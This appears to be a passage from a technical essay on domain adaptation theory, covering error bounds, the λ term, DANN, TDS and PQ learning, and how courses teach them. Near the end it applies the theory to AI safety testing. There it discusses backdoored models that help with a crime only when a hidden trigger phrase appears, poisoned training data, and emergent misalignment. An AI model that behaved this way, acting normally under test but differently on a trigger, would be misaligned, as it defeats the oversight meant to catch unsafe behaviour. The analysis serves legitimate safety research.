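Johansson and colleagues give an example in which a perfect domain-invariant representation exists, but the learner may not find it. Inputs are points in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 in the upper half. The source consists of the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target consists of the other two. The extractor may keep either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate.

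Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains, and each can classify the source perfectly. The vertical coordinate also works in the target. The horizontal one fails completely, because the points with label 1 are on the left in the source and on the right in the target. (The paper states one of the rules the wrong way round, but the conclusion is correct.) Either choice minimizes the training objective. This is the same problem as with the spam filter that could use either the sender or the topic, and no other method could solve it from these data.

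The trouble arises when an extractor gives different inputs the same features. Suppose a spam filter's extractor gives advertising and personal letters the same features. If 90 percent of these messages are advertising at work and 10 percent at home, a message with these features is spam with probability 0.9 at work and 0.1 at home. Every message still has the same label in both mailboxes, so covariate shift holds for the messages but not for the features.

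An invertible extractor, which gives every input different features, avoids this. But it cannot help with inputs that never occur in the source, because they share no features with any source input. To give such an input the same features as a source input, the extractor has to discard information, and the available data cannot determine whether that information matters.

Johansson and colleagues also argue that matching the two distributions is often unnecessary. What matters is whether the source covers the target. They propose the bound

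$$\epsilon_T \;\le\; \text{weighted source error} + d_{\text{supp}} + \eta$$

The weights are the usual ratios of target to source probability, but only for features that are common enough in the source. The term $d_{\text{supp}}$ measures how much more often the target has features that are rare or absent in the source. The last term, η, is the additional target error caused by information that the extractor discarded, and it is 0 for an invertible extractor.

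If the two mailboxes differ only in how much spam they contain, $d_{\text{supp}}$ can be 0, and there is no reason to align anything. If 30 percent of private mail consists of newsletters with features that never occur at work, $d_{\text{supp}}$ is 0.3. In the two-interval example, the weighted source error and $d_{\text{supp}}$ are both 0 after alignment, and η is 1. This bound therefore also has a term that cannot be estimated, which Johansson and colleagues label "unobservable".

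In one of their tests, Johansson and colleagues use a source with all ten digits and remove some digits from the target. If 0, 1 and 2 are missing, about 30 percent of the source images have no counterpart in the target, so perfect alignment would force a network with no source error to mislabel about 30 percent of the target images as 0, 1 or 2. They report that in examples of this kind, training on the source labels alone often does better than learning invariant features.

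### Three attempts to repair alignment

Yifan Wu and colleagues proposed a relaxed form of alignment in 2019. Training ensures that no feature is more than a set number of times as common in the target as in the source, but doesn't require the two feature distributions to be equal. If 20 percent of office mail and 60 percent of private mail is spam, a limit of three allows the features to separate spam from legitimate mail perfectly in both mailboxes, which exact alignment would rule out.

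In 2020 Remi Tachet des Combes, Han Zhao and two co-authors suggested correcting the label frequencies before aligning. They assume generalized label shift, which means that the features of each label have the same distribution in both domains. In the mailbox example, each spam message in the source gets a weight of 3 and each legitimate message a weight of 1/2, so the weighted source contains 60 percent spam, like the target. The learner can estimate these weights without target labels, as under ordinary label shift.

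Both proposals deal with label frequencies that differ between domains, but neither prevents the failure with the two intervals. In that example, the feature distribution and the label frequencies are the same in both domains, so relaxing the limit changes nothing and all the weights are 1. Generalized label shift does not hold, because features with label 1 lie above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target, but this can't be detected without target labels.

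A third approach changes the divergence. Long (2022), in *Domain Adaptation: Theory, Algorithms, and Open Library*, a talk at a machine learning conference, describes the disparity discrepancy. Unlike the HΔH-divergence, which covers all pairs of rules, it fixes the learner's own rule $h$ and compares it with every other rule:

$$d_h = \sup_{h' \in H}\,\bigl[\epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h')\bigr]$$

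If $h$ is the correct rule, this is essentially the narrower divergence that Hanneke and Kpotufe used in their example with threshold rules.

The margin disparity discrepancy also takes into account how confident a network is. A classifier usually gives every label a score and picks the label with the highest one. The margin is half the difference between the correct label's score and the highest score of any other label. The margin loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, and falls steadily to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen value ρ. If a filter gives a spam message a score of 3 for "spam" and 1 for "legitimate", the margin is 1, and for ρ = 2 the loss is 0.5. The margin disparity discrepancy applies to any number of labels, and its bound is closer to what networks minimise.

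To estimate the discrepancy, one trains a second classifier to agree with the first on the source and disagree with it on the target. In the newsletter example, this gives a useful warning. If the first classifier uses a cutoff of six promotional words, the second can use three. The two then agree on all office mail but disagree on every newsletter, so the discrepancy is 0.3.

The method then trains the extractor to remove this disagreement, which it can do by giving newsletters the same features as legitimate office mail. Both classifiers then classify every newsletter as legitimate, so no disagreement remains to signal a problem, but a user who regards newsletters as spam is no better off. For that user, λ has risen from 0 to 0.3.

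Long keeps λ in the bounds for all these versions. The talk also includes a theorem that, under certain conditions, the margin method reaches its optimum only when the two feature distributions are identical. At that optimum, the method's target error has the same lower bound as DANN's when the label frequencies differ.

### What the lectures say about λ

The slides for *Transfer Learning* (Ester, 2022), a course at Simon Fraser University, go from the theory to DANN in a few steps. Ester starts with the version of the 2010 bound that contains the total variation distance and the difference between the labelling functions. That difference is "assumed to be small", which leaves the source error and the distance to minimise. Because total variation cannot be estimated from samples, Ester replaces it with a divergence that depends on H and has the network learn features that make this divergence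 small.

Two of these steps need more justification than the slides give. First, the bound needs λ once its divergence depends on H, as the interleaved points showed. Second, Ester makes the assumption about labels for the original inputs, but the network needs it to hold for the features. In the two-interval example, it holds for the inputs and fails for the features. A student who follows the argument would have no reason to expect DANN to fail in that example.

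Long is more explicit, and in the talk proves the bound, names the joint error and lists "Small ideal joint error" as an assumption. But when Long then chooses features that minimise the divergence, the talk does not revisit whether the assumption still holds for the new features. The theoretical part includes no counterexample, although Zhao and colleagues had published theirs three years earlier.

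The derivation of DANN also contains a slip. Long bounds the divergence by the probability that the domain classifier is right about a source input plus the probability that it is right about a target input. Even for identical domains, this sum is 1, the largest value the divergence can have on the talk's scale. Subtracting 1 from the sum would fix the bound. The slip does not affect training, because a constant does not change which features are best.

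Gokhale, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, calls distribution shift "unavoidable for models that learn from data" in the undated slides *Domain Adaptation*. For the theory, Gokhale refers students to two papers, including the 2010 paper with the bound. How much students learn about λ therefore depends on the reading and on what Gokhale explains in class.

Zhao (2024) treats the problem in the most detail, in *Robust Learning under Distribution Shifts*, a lecture at a summer school in Okinawa. Zhao presents DANN as a method for minimising the first two terms of the bound, then asks whether it is guaranteed to work. Zhao goes through the example with the two intervals, asks students what went wrong, and answers that λ is 1. Zhao anticipates the objection that this is "just a worst-case example" and responds with the lower bound and the digit experiment. A later slide puts the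 bounds for raw inputs and for features side by side, with the words "Blow up" next to λ.

| Lecturer | Label term | What the slides say about it | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ester | Difference between labelling functions | Assumed to be small | No |
| Long | λ | Assumed to be small | No |
| Gokhale | Left to the reading | Left to the reading | Left to the reading |
| Zhao | λ | Can grow when the features change | Yes |

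Zhao then presents a bound from the 2019 paper that is "free of the original λ* term". It replaces that term with the average difference between the labelling functions and keeps a divergence that depends on H. Zhao states on the slide that the bound holds for any class of rules, but the interleaved points are again a counterexample. The bound does hold if H contains the labelling functions of both domains. Zhao and colleagues also omit this condition in the paper, where they conclude that under covariate shift it is enough to match the distributions and achieve a small source error.

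The notation can also confuse students. Ganin and colleagues use λ for the weight of the domain loss, which the designer chooses freely. Long does the same on one slide and uses λ for the joint error on another. A student who has learned to "tune λ" in a programming exercise could easily miss that no one can set or measure the λ in the bound without target labels.

Zhao ends the theoretical part with two conditions that together would remove the problem. The distribution of the features and the label probabilities given those features should both be the same in every domain. DANN aims at the first condition. Invariant risk minimization (2019) aims at the second by looking for features on which a single classifier is optimal in several labelled domains at once. That gives some evidence about the second condition in those domains, but the target domain has no labels to check it with.

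### Teaching after large pretrained models

In 2022, Ester and Long both taught adversarial alignment as a main method for target domains without labels. Ester first covered pretraining, for cases where some target labels are available to fine-tune the network.

Zhao's 2024 lecture shifts the emphasis, using DANN mainly to explain why alignment can fail. The last eleven of its 46 slides cover "new paradigms" based on large pretrained models. One describes the possible labels in words and uses a model trained on images and text to find the best match. Another averages the weights of a model before and after training on a new task. A third represents a task as the difference between two sets of weights and adds that difference to a model or subtracts it. Zhao gives no error bound for any of them and lists why and when the third works as an open question.

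Furnari's 2026 course still teaches unsupervised domain adaptation as part of deep learning. But a handful of courses is too few to show how common the topic is elsewhere, or whether adversarial alignment is still the usual way to teach it.

Pretraining on a large part of the internet probably includes many newsletters, so the model can recognise them as a separate kind of mail even if the office mailbox contains none. It still cannot tell from unlabelled messages whether a particular user wants them. But the user can now tell it in a sentence, which gives the model information about the target labels that neither the office mail nor the unlabelled private mail contains.

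## What can be checked without target labels

A user can answer the question about the newsletters in one sentence, but developers often have nobody to ask. With only labelled office mail and unlabelled private mail, they can estimate every term of the 2010 bound except λ, the joint error.

### Estimating λ

If some rule in H fits the cat and dog pictures perfectly, λ is 1 when the target labels are swapped and 0 when they are not. The learner receives the same data either way, so any estimate of λ is off by at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) uses the same kind of reversal in a proof.

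Covariate shift rules out the reversal. Under this assumption, if every target input can also occur in the source, a learner can estimate any rule's target error by weighting its source mistakes. It could in principle search H for the rule with the lowest sum of source and target errors. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, point out that this search is a new optimisation problem, and that finding an upper bound on λ is as hard as the original task. The search is also unnecessary, because the same weights can be used to estimate the target error of the rule the developer wants to use.

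Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2019), in *On the analysis of adaptability in multi-source domain adaptation*, allow a few target labels and change the definition of λ. They work with several source domains. For each domain they take the function that gives every input its probability of having label 1, and rescale it so that it becomes a distribution over inputs. Their version of λ is

$$\lambda_W = \min_h \sum_i \alpha_i\, W_2^2(h, f_i)$$

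where the $f_i$ are the rescaled functions of the sources and the target, the $\alpha_i$ are weights, and $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances. The best $h$ is a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of distributions. On a line it is easy to compute from samples of equal size: sort each sample, then average the smallest values, the second smallest, and so on. The samples 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 8 have the barycentre 2, 3, 5.5.

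The paper proves that the barycentre exists and is unique, and that the true $\lambda_W$ is at most its estimate plus an allowance for sampling error. For one-dimensional inputs, this allowance shrinks as the number of domains grows. If the number of domains is fixed, part of the allowance remains however large the samples are.

The first experiment used two sources, with 600 labelled source points and 40 labelled target points. When the two classes lay in nearly the same places in all domains, the estimate was 0.008. Reversing the target labels raised it to 0.056 but left the distances between the inputs unchanged. The second experiment used five sources, each shaped like two interlocking half-moons, and a target of 20 labelled points, rotated by up to 360 degrees. The estimate rose and fell with the target error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, but the distances between unlabelled points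 did not.

$\lambda_W$ can detect a reversal, but it can't replace λ in the 2010 bound, because it is a minimum over all distributions and so does not depend on H. The rescaling also discards information. If every input has label 1 with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.1 in the target, the two rescaled functions are identical and $\lambda_W$ is 0, although λ is 1. Someone with 20 labelled target points can instead test the source classifier on them, which estimates its target error with a standard error of at most 0.11.

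### Bounds for neural networks

Breitholtz and Johansson asked whether any published bound gives a usable number for a neural network. They listed 25 bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed the value of its whole bound. Even under covariate shift and full overlap, 22 of the 25 contain a term that cannot be estimated.

They then computed four bounds themselves, on two tasks that they built so that the domains overlap:

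| | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Plain digits (MNIST) and digits over photographs (MNIST-M), with the MNIST-M share rising from 1/12 for zeros to 10/12 for nines | The CheXpert collection and 20 percent of ChestX-ray14, 246,072 images in all |
| Target | The remaining images from both collections | The other 89,696 images of ChestX-ray14 |
| Question | Is the digit below 5? | Does the X-ray show no disease? |
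| Largest weight | About 11 | About 11 |

The largest weight is the highest ratio of target to source probability. ChestX-ray14 supplies all of the target images but only 9 percent of the source images, so this ratio is about 11. The researchers trained three networks: a small image network called LeNet-5, a fully connected network, and the much larger ResNet50.

All four bounds are PAC-Bayesian, so they concern the average error of networks drawn at random around the trained one. The bound with importance weights reads

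$$\text{average target error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\text{weighted source error} + \beta_\infty\,\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)\,m}$$

Here $\beta_\infty$ is the largest weight, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses, and KL measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Suppose KL is 1,000, $m$ is 172,000, γ is 1/2 and δ is 0.05. The last term is then 0.012 without the factor $\beta_\infty$ and 0.13 if that factor is 11. So a modest shift between domains can make an acceptable sampling term much larger.

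With an ordinary prior, the KL divergence between posterior and prior was so large that all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks. The researchers therefore learned the prior from data. They trained the network for one pass over part of the source sample and centred the prior on the result. Then they continued training on the whole sample, centred the posterior on the final network, and evaluated the bounds on the part not used for the prior. This reduced the divergence and brought some of the bounds below 1.

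Germain and colleagues' 2013 bound was the lowest, but one of its terms requires target labels, which the researchers supplied for the comparison. The weighted bound was slightly higher, and it was the tightest that could be computed without target labels. None of the bounds was tight enough to show when to stop training.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers treated the weights as known exactly, whereas a developer would have to estimate them. They acknowledge that covariate shift "cannot be verified statistically" and that popular benchmarks violate the overlap assumption. For example, photographs of house numbers and scans of handwritten digits have practically no images in common.

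The next three approaches provide something weaker than a bound that always applies. All three appeared after Redko and Habrard's 2019 book, so students won't find them there.

### Testing the target inputs first

In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, the learner may refuse to adapt. It receives the usual labelled source sample and unlabelled target sample, and either rejects them or accepts and returns a rule. Klivans and colleagues impose two requirements, each of which must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

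- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its rule has a target error of at most ε when λ is 0. For larger λ the limit is ε plus an amount that depends on λ, usually a constant multiple of it.
- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Without the second requirement, a learner could reject everything.

One such test for cutoff rules is to measure the share of target mail on which the remaining rules disagree. Cutoffs from three to six promotional words all fit the office mail, but they disagree about messages with three to five such words. If 30 percent of private mail falls in this range, the learner rejects. If 1 percent does and λ is 0, any of these cutoffs has a target error of at most about 1 percent, and the learner can accept.

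The 2010 bound already provides a TDS learner, which estimates the divergence and accepts if it is small, in which case the target error is at most $2\lambda + \varepsilon$. But according to Klivans and colleagues, all known algorithms for computing the divergence take exponential time, even for halfspaces, which generalise straight-line boundaries to many dimensions. They contribute a set of tests that run much faster.

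The most general test compares moments, which are averages of products of input features. For a spam filter, these could include the average number of promotional words, the average square of that number, and the average of that number times the number of links. If any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably between the two samples, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign.

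This works if every rule in H has a pair of "sandwiching" polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it, whose squared difference is small on average in the source. That squared difference is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the source and target moments match, the two polynomials are also close in the target, and the rule lies between them. The fitted polynomial is close to both in the source, so by the same argument it is close to both in the target.

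If the sandwiching polynomials have degree at most $k$ and some technical conditions hold, the main theorem guarantees a target error of at most $32\lambda + \varepsilon$ when the test accepts. The running time for $p$ features grows roughly like $p^k$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3 percent, the error bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. For halfspaces through the origin, another test runs in time polynomial in $p$ and $1/\varepsilon$, again with an error of at most a constant multiple of $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$.

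The results also require source inputs with a known and convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction or independent coin tosses. Word counts in real mail follow neither. For some classes of rules, every TDS learner needs impractically many examples. One such class is the monotone rules on $p$ yes-or-no features, where changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns the output from 1 to 0. For large $p$, a TDS learner for this class needs at least $2^{0.04p}$ source examples or at least that many target examples. For 1,000 features, the formula gives about a trillion.

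*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the first algorithms were also allowed to reject because of a very small shift. A tolerant learner must accept whenever the two input distributions are close. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) relaxes the condition on the polynomials and presents learners that accept a wider range of harmless shifts. It mentions that users of large pretrained models need to certify that a model is safe to deploy.

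TDS learning avoids the first impossibility theorem by dropping the premise that a learner must always return a rule. If the private mailbox contains only newsletters, the learner rejects and makes no mistakes. The second theorem still applies. When the inputs are unchanged but every label is reversed, completeness requires the learner to accept, and its rule is then wrong about nearly every input. Klivans and colleagues use this case to prove that no TDS learner can guarantee an error much below λ. They call the case contrived and assume, like most of the field, that a small λ is not unrealistic.

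*Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes the goal as either achieving low test error or reliably detecting a shift that is too severe. "Shift" here presumably means a shift in the inputs, because the tests use no target labels.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Rejecting the whole private mailbox is wasteful if only 30 percent of it is unfamiliar. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner abstain on individual inputs. They call this PQ learning, after their symbols for the source distribution $P$ and the target distribution $Q$. The learner returns a rule together with a region of inputs on which to use it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, these must satisfy

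$$\Pr_S[\text{abstain}] + \Pr_T[\text{accept and mislabel}] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The definition limits abstention on the source, even though the user cares about the target, because no general limit on target abstention is possible. The target may consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs. The definition still implies that the learner rarely abstains on familiar target inputs. For example, abstentions on inputs that are at most twice as common in the target as in the source have a total target probability of at most 2ε.

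Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a rule $h$ on the labelled source sample.
2. Look for another rule in H that agrees with $h$ on the source sample but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target sample, counting only inputs not yet excluded.
3. If there is one, exclude every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop and use $h$ on the remaining inputs.

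Each round excludes more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. In the newsletter example, suppose $h$ uses a cutoff of six. A cutoff of three agrees with $h$ on all office mail and disagrees on every newsletter, so the filter abstains on the newsletters and sorts the other 70 percent of private mail. If the private mailbox contains only newsletters, the filter abstains on everything, so it makes no errors but sorts no mail.

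The proof assumes that H contains the correct rule. That rule fits the source labels perfectly, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share ε of the target sample, the correct rule would disagree with $h$ on more than that share, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

For $n$ labelled source examples, $n$ unlabelled target examples and a class of VC dimension $d$, the main theorem sets

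$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\,\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\,\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the filter abstains on at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of source inputs, and the probability that it accepts and mislabels a target input is at most $2\varepsilon^*$. For cutoff rules with $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 messages from each mailbox, these limits are 9 and 19 percent. With a million messages, they fall to about 1 and 2 percent. The limits hold without any assumption about the target inputs, and a similar theorem holds even if an adversary who knows $h$ chooses them.

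Such an adversary could find one spam message that the filter passes and send it a thousand times. A filter that decides where to abstain before seeing any target data has no defence against this. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated the attack with handwritten letters. In another test, the source had only lower-case letters and the target also included capitals. They report high accuracy for a simple variant of Rejectron, which abstained mostly on the adversarial letters and the capitals.

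PQ learning does not require the learner to label every target input. It still assumes that the correct labels follow one unchanged rule, and in the main theorem this rule must belong to H, so λ is 0. Goldwasser and colleagues state that they do not address changes in the labels. The six interleaved target points show what happens when the assumption fails. If Rejectron starts from the all-0 rule, the only other way to fit the source is a threshold that labels the first target point 1. For any ε below 1/6, Rejectron then excludes that point, accepts the other five and mislabels all of them.

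Small violations also weaken the guarantee. If some rule in H has an error of at most η in both domains, no learner can guarantee much less than $\sqrt{\eta}$ for errors and abstentions, so an η of 1 percent can mean error and abstention rates of about 10 percent. Abstaining can also be unfair. Commercial classifiers that guess gender from photographs were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their developers had trained them on light-skinned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system that abstained mostly on dark-skinned faces would also do harm, and they advise collecting more diverse data instead.

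Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best rule in H for any labelled sample, which can be very slow. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster algorithms for source inputs with a known, convenient distribution. One class of rules they handle includes "flag a message if it contains *free* and *offer*, or *prize* and *click*". With $s$ such combinations and $p$ independent, evenly split yes-or-no features, the running time is $p^{O(\log^2 s)}$, while the previous best grew roughly like $p^{\sqrt{s}}$.

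Their guarantee covers λ above 0. Let $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_T$ be the source and target errors of the rule that achieves λ, and let η now be the allowed share of source abstentions. The probability of accepting and mislabelling a target input is at most

$$\lambda_T + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\bigl(\lambda_S + \text{lowest source error in } H\bigr) + \varepsilon$$

If $\lambda_T$ is 2 percent and the two source errors are 1 percent each, a filter that may abstain on 10 percent of office mail has a limit of 22 percent plus ε. Allowing it to abstain on half of the office mail lowers the limit to 6 percent plus ε. The developer cannot calculate either limit without target labels, because both depend on how λ divides between the domains.

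Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the idea to sequences of actions. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in a new one. For example, a carmaker may have full records from its own fleet but only dashcam videos from other cities. The learner follows one policy that fits the recorded actions, compares it at each step with a small set of other policies that also fit, and stops at the first disagreement.

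With $n$ recorded journeys from each environment and a finite set Π of deterministic policies, how often the policy stops in the training environment shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$. So does its extra cost over the expert in the new environment before it stops, as a share of the highest possible cost. The basic theorem assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both environments and that Π contains it. The theorem does not cover what happens after the policy stops, so in the paper's example of a self-driving car that pulls over in a blizzard, the guarantee is useful only to the extent that pulling over is safe.

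### Bounding error through disagreement

Some users need an answer for every input and an estimate of how often it is wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the difference that Long's disparity discrepancy maximises:

$$\Delta(h,h') = \epsilon_T(h,h') - \epsilon_S(h,h')$$

If $y^*$ is the correct labelling, the target error of $h$ is exactly its source error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody knows $y^*$ in the target, so they train a second classifier, the critic, to make this difference as large as possible. They then assume that the critic $h'$ is at least as bad for $h$ as the truth:

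$$\Delta(h,y^*) \;\le\; \Delta(h,h')$$

Under this assumption, with $n_S$ labelled source examples and $n_T$ unlabelled target examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

The hats mark estimates from samples. With 10,000 examples from each domain and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is about 0.03. In the newsletter example, cutoffs of six and three have a discrepancy of 0.3, so the bound is 0.3 plus the sampling term. The bound holds for both users and is nearly exact for the one who regards newsletters as spam.

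The impossibility theorems allow the worst possible target labels for the learner. Rosenfeld and Garg drop this assumption, arguing that real labels are not chosen to defeat a particular classifier. If they were, they note, we would see classifiers with exactly 0 percent accuracy. When every reasonably simple labeling rule that fits the source data implies that a classifier has low target error, they consider it more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complicated.

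This assumption is plausible but may fail. Apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound, as they point out, so the theorem does not derive the guarantee from anything weaker. Suppose the target contains the same pictures as the source, but with the cat and dog labels swapped. A critic that agrees with $h$ on the source pictures then also agrees with it on the target pictures, so the discrepancy is about 0, although a good source classifier has a target error close to 1.

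The case for the bet is therefore empirical. The researchers used eleven image datasets, including satellite photographs and medical scans, and networks pretrained on ImageNet. They had the target labels, so they could check each prediction. Their critics were linear classifiers that used either the network's features or only the scores it gives each label. The table compares the critics' predictions with those of three methods that predict accuracy from a network's confidence. A prediction "holds" if the true error is no larger than the predicted error.

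| Method | Average gap between predicted and true accuracy | Predictions that hold | Predictions that hold after domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.11 | 12% | 2% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.07 | 30% | 18% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.07 | 26% | 18% |
| Critic using features | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |
| Critic using label scores | 0.15 | 99% | 75% |

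The first two columns of figures exclude networks with domain-adversarial training. The confidence methods came closer to the true error on average, but they usually underestimated it, and by more as it rose. The critic that used label scores failed in about 1 of 90 cases, which is consistent with the chosen δ of 1 percent. Its predictions were off by 15 percentage points on average, partly because some target samples were very small. With 68 target examples, the sampling term alone is about 0.19.

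The last column shows where the assumption is weakest. A critic relies on differences between the domains, which DANN and similar methods remove. In these experiments, the critic that used label scores then underestimated the error in a quarter of the cases, by about 5 percentage points on average.

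## Whether teachers connect the theory to untested AI behaviour

Developers of an AI system also lack labels for the inputs it receives after release, because they have judged its behaviour only in tests. People who write and teach about AI safety often describe this difficulty, and some discuss covariate shift by name. But two papers that link distribution shift to safety do not cite the 2010 bound or the impossibility theorems, and three university courses do not include them in their slides or published topics.

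### Papers on distribution shift and safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems, including robustness to a change in distribution. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot trained in factories. In an office, it might use cleaning materials that are too harsh or try to wash the pets with soap. They want a model that often does well on new inputs and detects when it is doing badly.

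They come close to stating the main lesson of the theory. Several of the methods they review assume covariate shift, which they call "untestable". They explain that this matters for safety because a system could fail without anyone noticing. They add that other assumptions, such as label shift, are usually easier to test. Suppose again that a certain word appears in 10 percent of spam and 5 percent of legitimate mail. Under label shift, it must appear in 5 to 10 percent of private mail. A rate of 20 percent would show that the assumption is false, while a rate of 8 percent would be consistent with the assumption but would not prove it.

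Amodei and colleagues also discuss estimating a model's error on new inputs without labels, by assuming that certain mistakes are independent. Suppose three equally accurate filters make independent mistakes, and any two agree on 82 percent of private mail. Their error rate could be 10 percent, because two such filters would both be right on 81 percent of messages and both wrong on 1 percent. But an error rate of 90 percent would also give 82 percent agreement, so choosing between the two rates requires knowing that the filters are better than chance.

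The reference list includes a paper on domain-adversarial networks and one of Blitzer's papers on sentiment classification, but no paper led by Ben-David. Readers learn that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption, but not that it may be insufficient for domain adaptation to succeed even when it holds.

In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider earlier comparisons between the two fields too informal, and match specific kinds of shift with specific safety problems. One of these problems is inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained model pursues its training objective. In their example, a driving agent trained where traffic jams occur only in the daytime may associate jams with light and fail to respond to one at night. Similarly, a language model that learns about safety mainly from multiple-choice questions may associate safe answers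 with that format and give unsafe answers to open questions.

The training data alone is not enough to determine which feature matters, as with the mail that a filter could sort by sender or by topic. Liu and colleagues recommend methods for removing such spurious correlations, but many of these methods need either several environments in which the correlation differs or prior knowledge of which feature is misleading.

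The comparison with inner alignment is also looser than they suggest. They write that the training procedure "turns into the mesa-optimizer". But the 2019 paper they cite for this term, by Hubinger and colleagues, defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. A spam filter that relies on the sender makes mistakes without doing any such search.

Liu and colleagues cite more than 200 works, none of them led by Ben-David. They probably knew his work, because one of them, Qi Lei, taught the 2023 lecture at New York University that states the 2010 bound.

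### What courses cover

Beery's (2024) lecture *Out-of-distribution generalization*, part of a deep learning course at MIT, introduces the subject with a page from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Much of the lecture is about shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not under realistic shifts. For example, one network was more likely to classify a tumour as malignant if the picture contained a ruler.

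Beery also presents distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among all distributions within a set distance of the training data. This protects the user if the new distribution is within that distance, but the distance depends on labels as well as inputs, so checking the condition for a new domain requires labels from it. The slides leave domain adaptation to the next lecture and include neither the 2010 bound nor the impossibility theorems. Beery finally recommends collecting training data that represent the target, saying this "works better than any algorithm".

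UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) covers topics including attacks on models, poisoned training data, privacy and watermarks. One student presentation was on randomized smoothing, a technique that can prove that small changes to a given input won't change a classifier's answer. Such a proof does not extend to inputs unlike anything the developer has checked.

The theory would fit most obviously in the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto. The course's ninth week covers formal verification, monitoring and "statistical versus worst-case guarantees", but the list of topics does not mention domain adaptation.

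| Material | Related topics | Ben-David bound or impossibility theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Covariate shift, weighting, estimating error without labels | None in the references |
| Liu and colleagues | Spurious correlations, backdoors, inner alignment | None in the references |
| Beery | Shortcuts, robust optimisation | None on the slides |
| UC San Diego | Adversarial attacks, poisoned data | None in the schedule |
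| Fields Institute | Verification, statistical and worst-case guarantees | None in the list of topics |

A schedule is only an outline, so a lecturer may still mention a theorem in class.

Students in Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course on AI safety, could follow the proofs, since the course requires proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), the course's teacher, Boaz Barak, mentions worst-case behaviour as one reason safety is hard to measure. According to *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, a group of students presents a small experiment at every lecture. The first was on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

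D2L, a general textbook, does present the theory alongside ethical questions. Its chapter on distribution shift contains the example of swapped cat and dog labels and a warning that some problems lead beyond statistics to hard philosophical questions about the use of algorithms.

### Where the comparison holds

The theory applies to safety testing if we treat the test inputs as the source domain and the inputs after release as the target domain. If the label records whether the model's response is acceptable, the target error is the probability of an unacceptable response after release.

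Suppose one model always refuses to help with a certain crime, while another helps if the request contains a particular phrase. If the phrase never occurs in testing, both models have the same test results. The argument about two indistinguishable tasks in the 2010 theorems then implies that a reviewer who sees only these results, however many there are, is wrong about one of the models at least half the time.

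Some models behave normally until a trigger appears. Liu and colleagues describe backdoor attacks, in which an attacker causes this by planting examples in the training data.

But with the newsletters, the developer knows what the filter will do and not what the user wants, whereas with the hidden phrase, the developer knows what the model should do but not which input will make it do something else. Unlabelled inputs from real use would help with the phrase, because the developer could look at the requests that contain it and judge the responses. In the impossibility theorems, the learner fails even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs. The theorems therefore fit best where nobody can judge the responses, for instance when a model writes software that is too complicated for its reviewers.

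Developers can also look inside a model. Some of the backdoor detectors that Liu and colleagues cite search for unusual patterns in neuron activity. The theorems do not rule this out, because they concern learners that receive only samples.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 independent tests at random from some distribution, and the model passes all of them. If its failure rate on that distribution is $p$, the chance of such a result is

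$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

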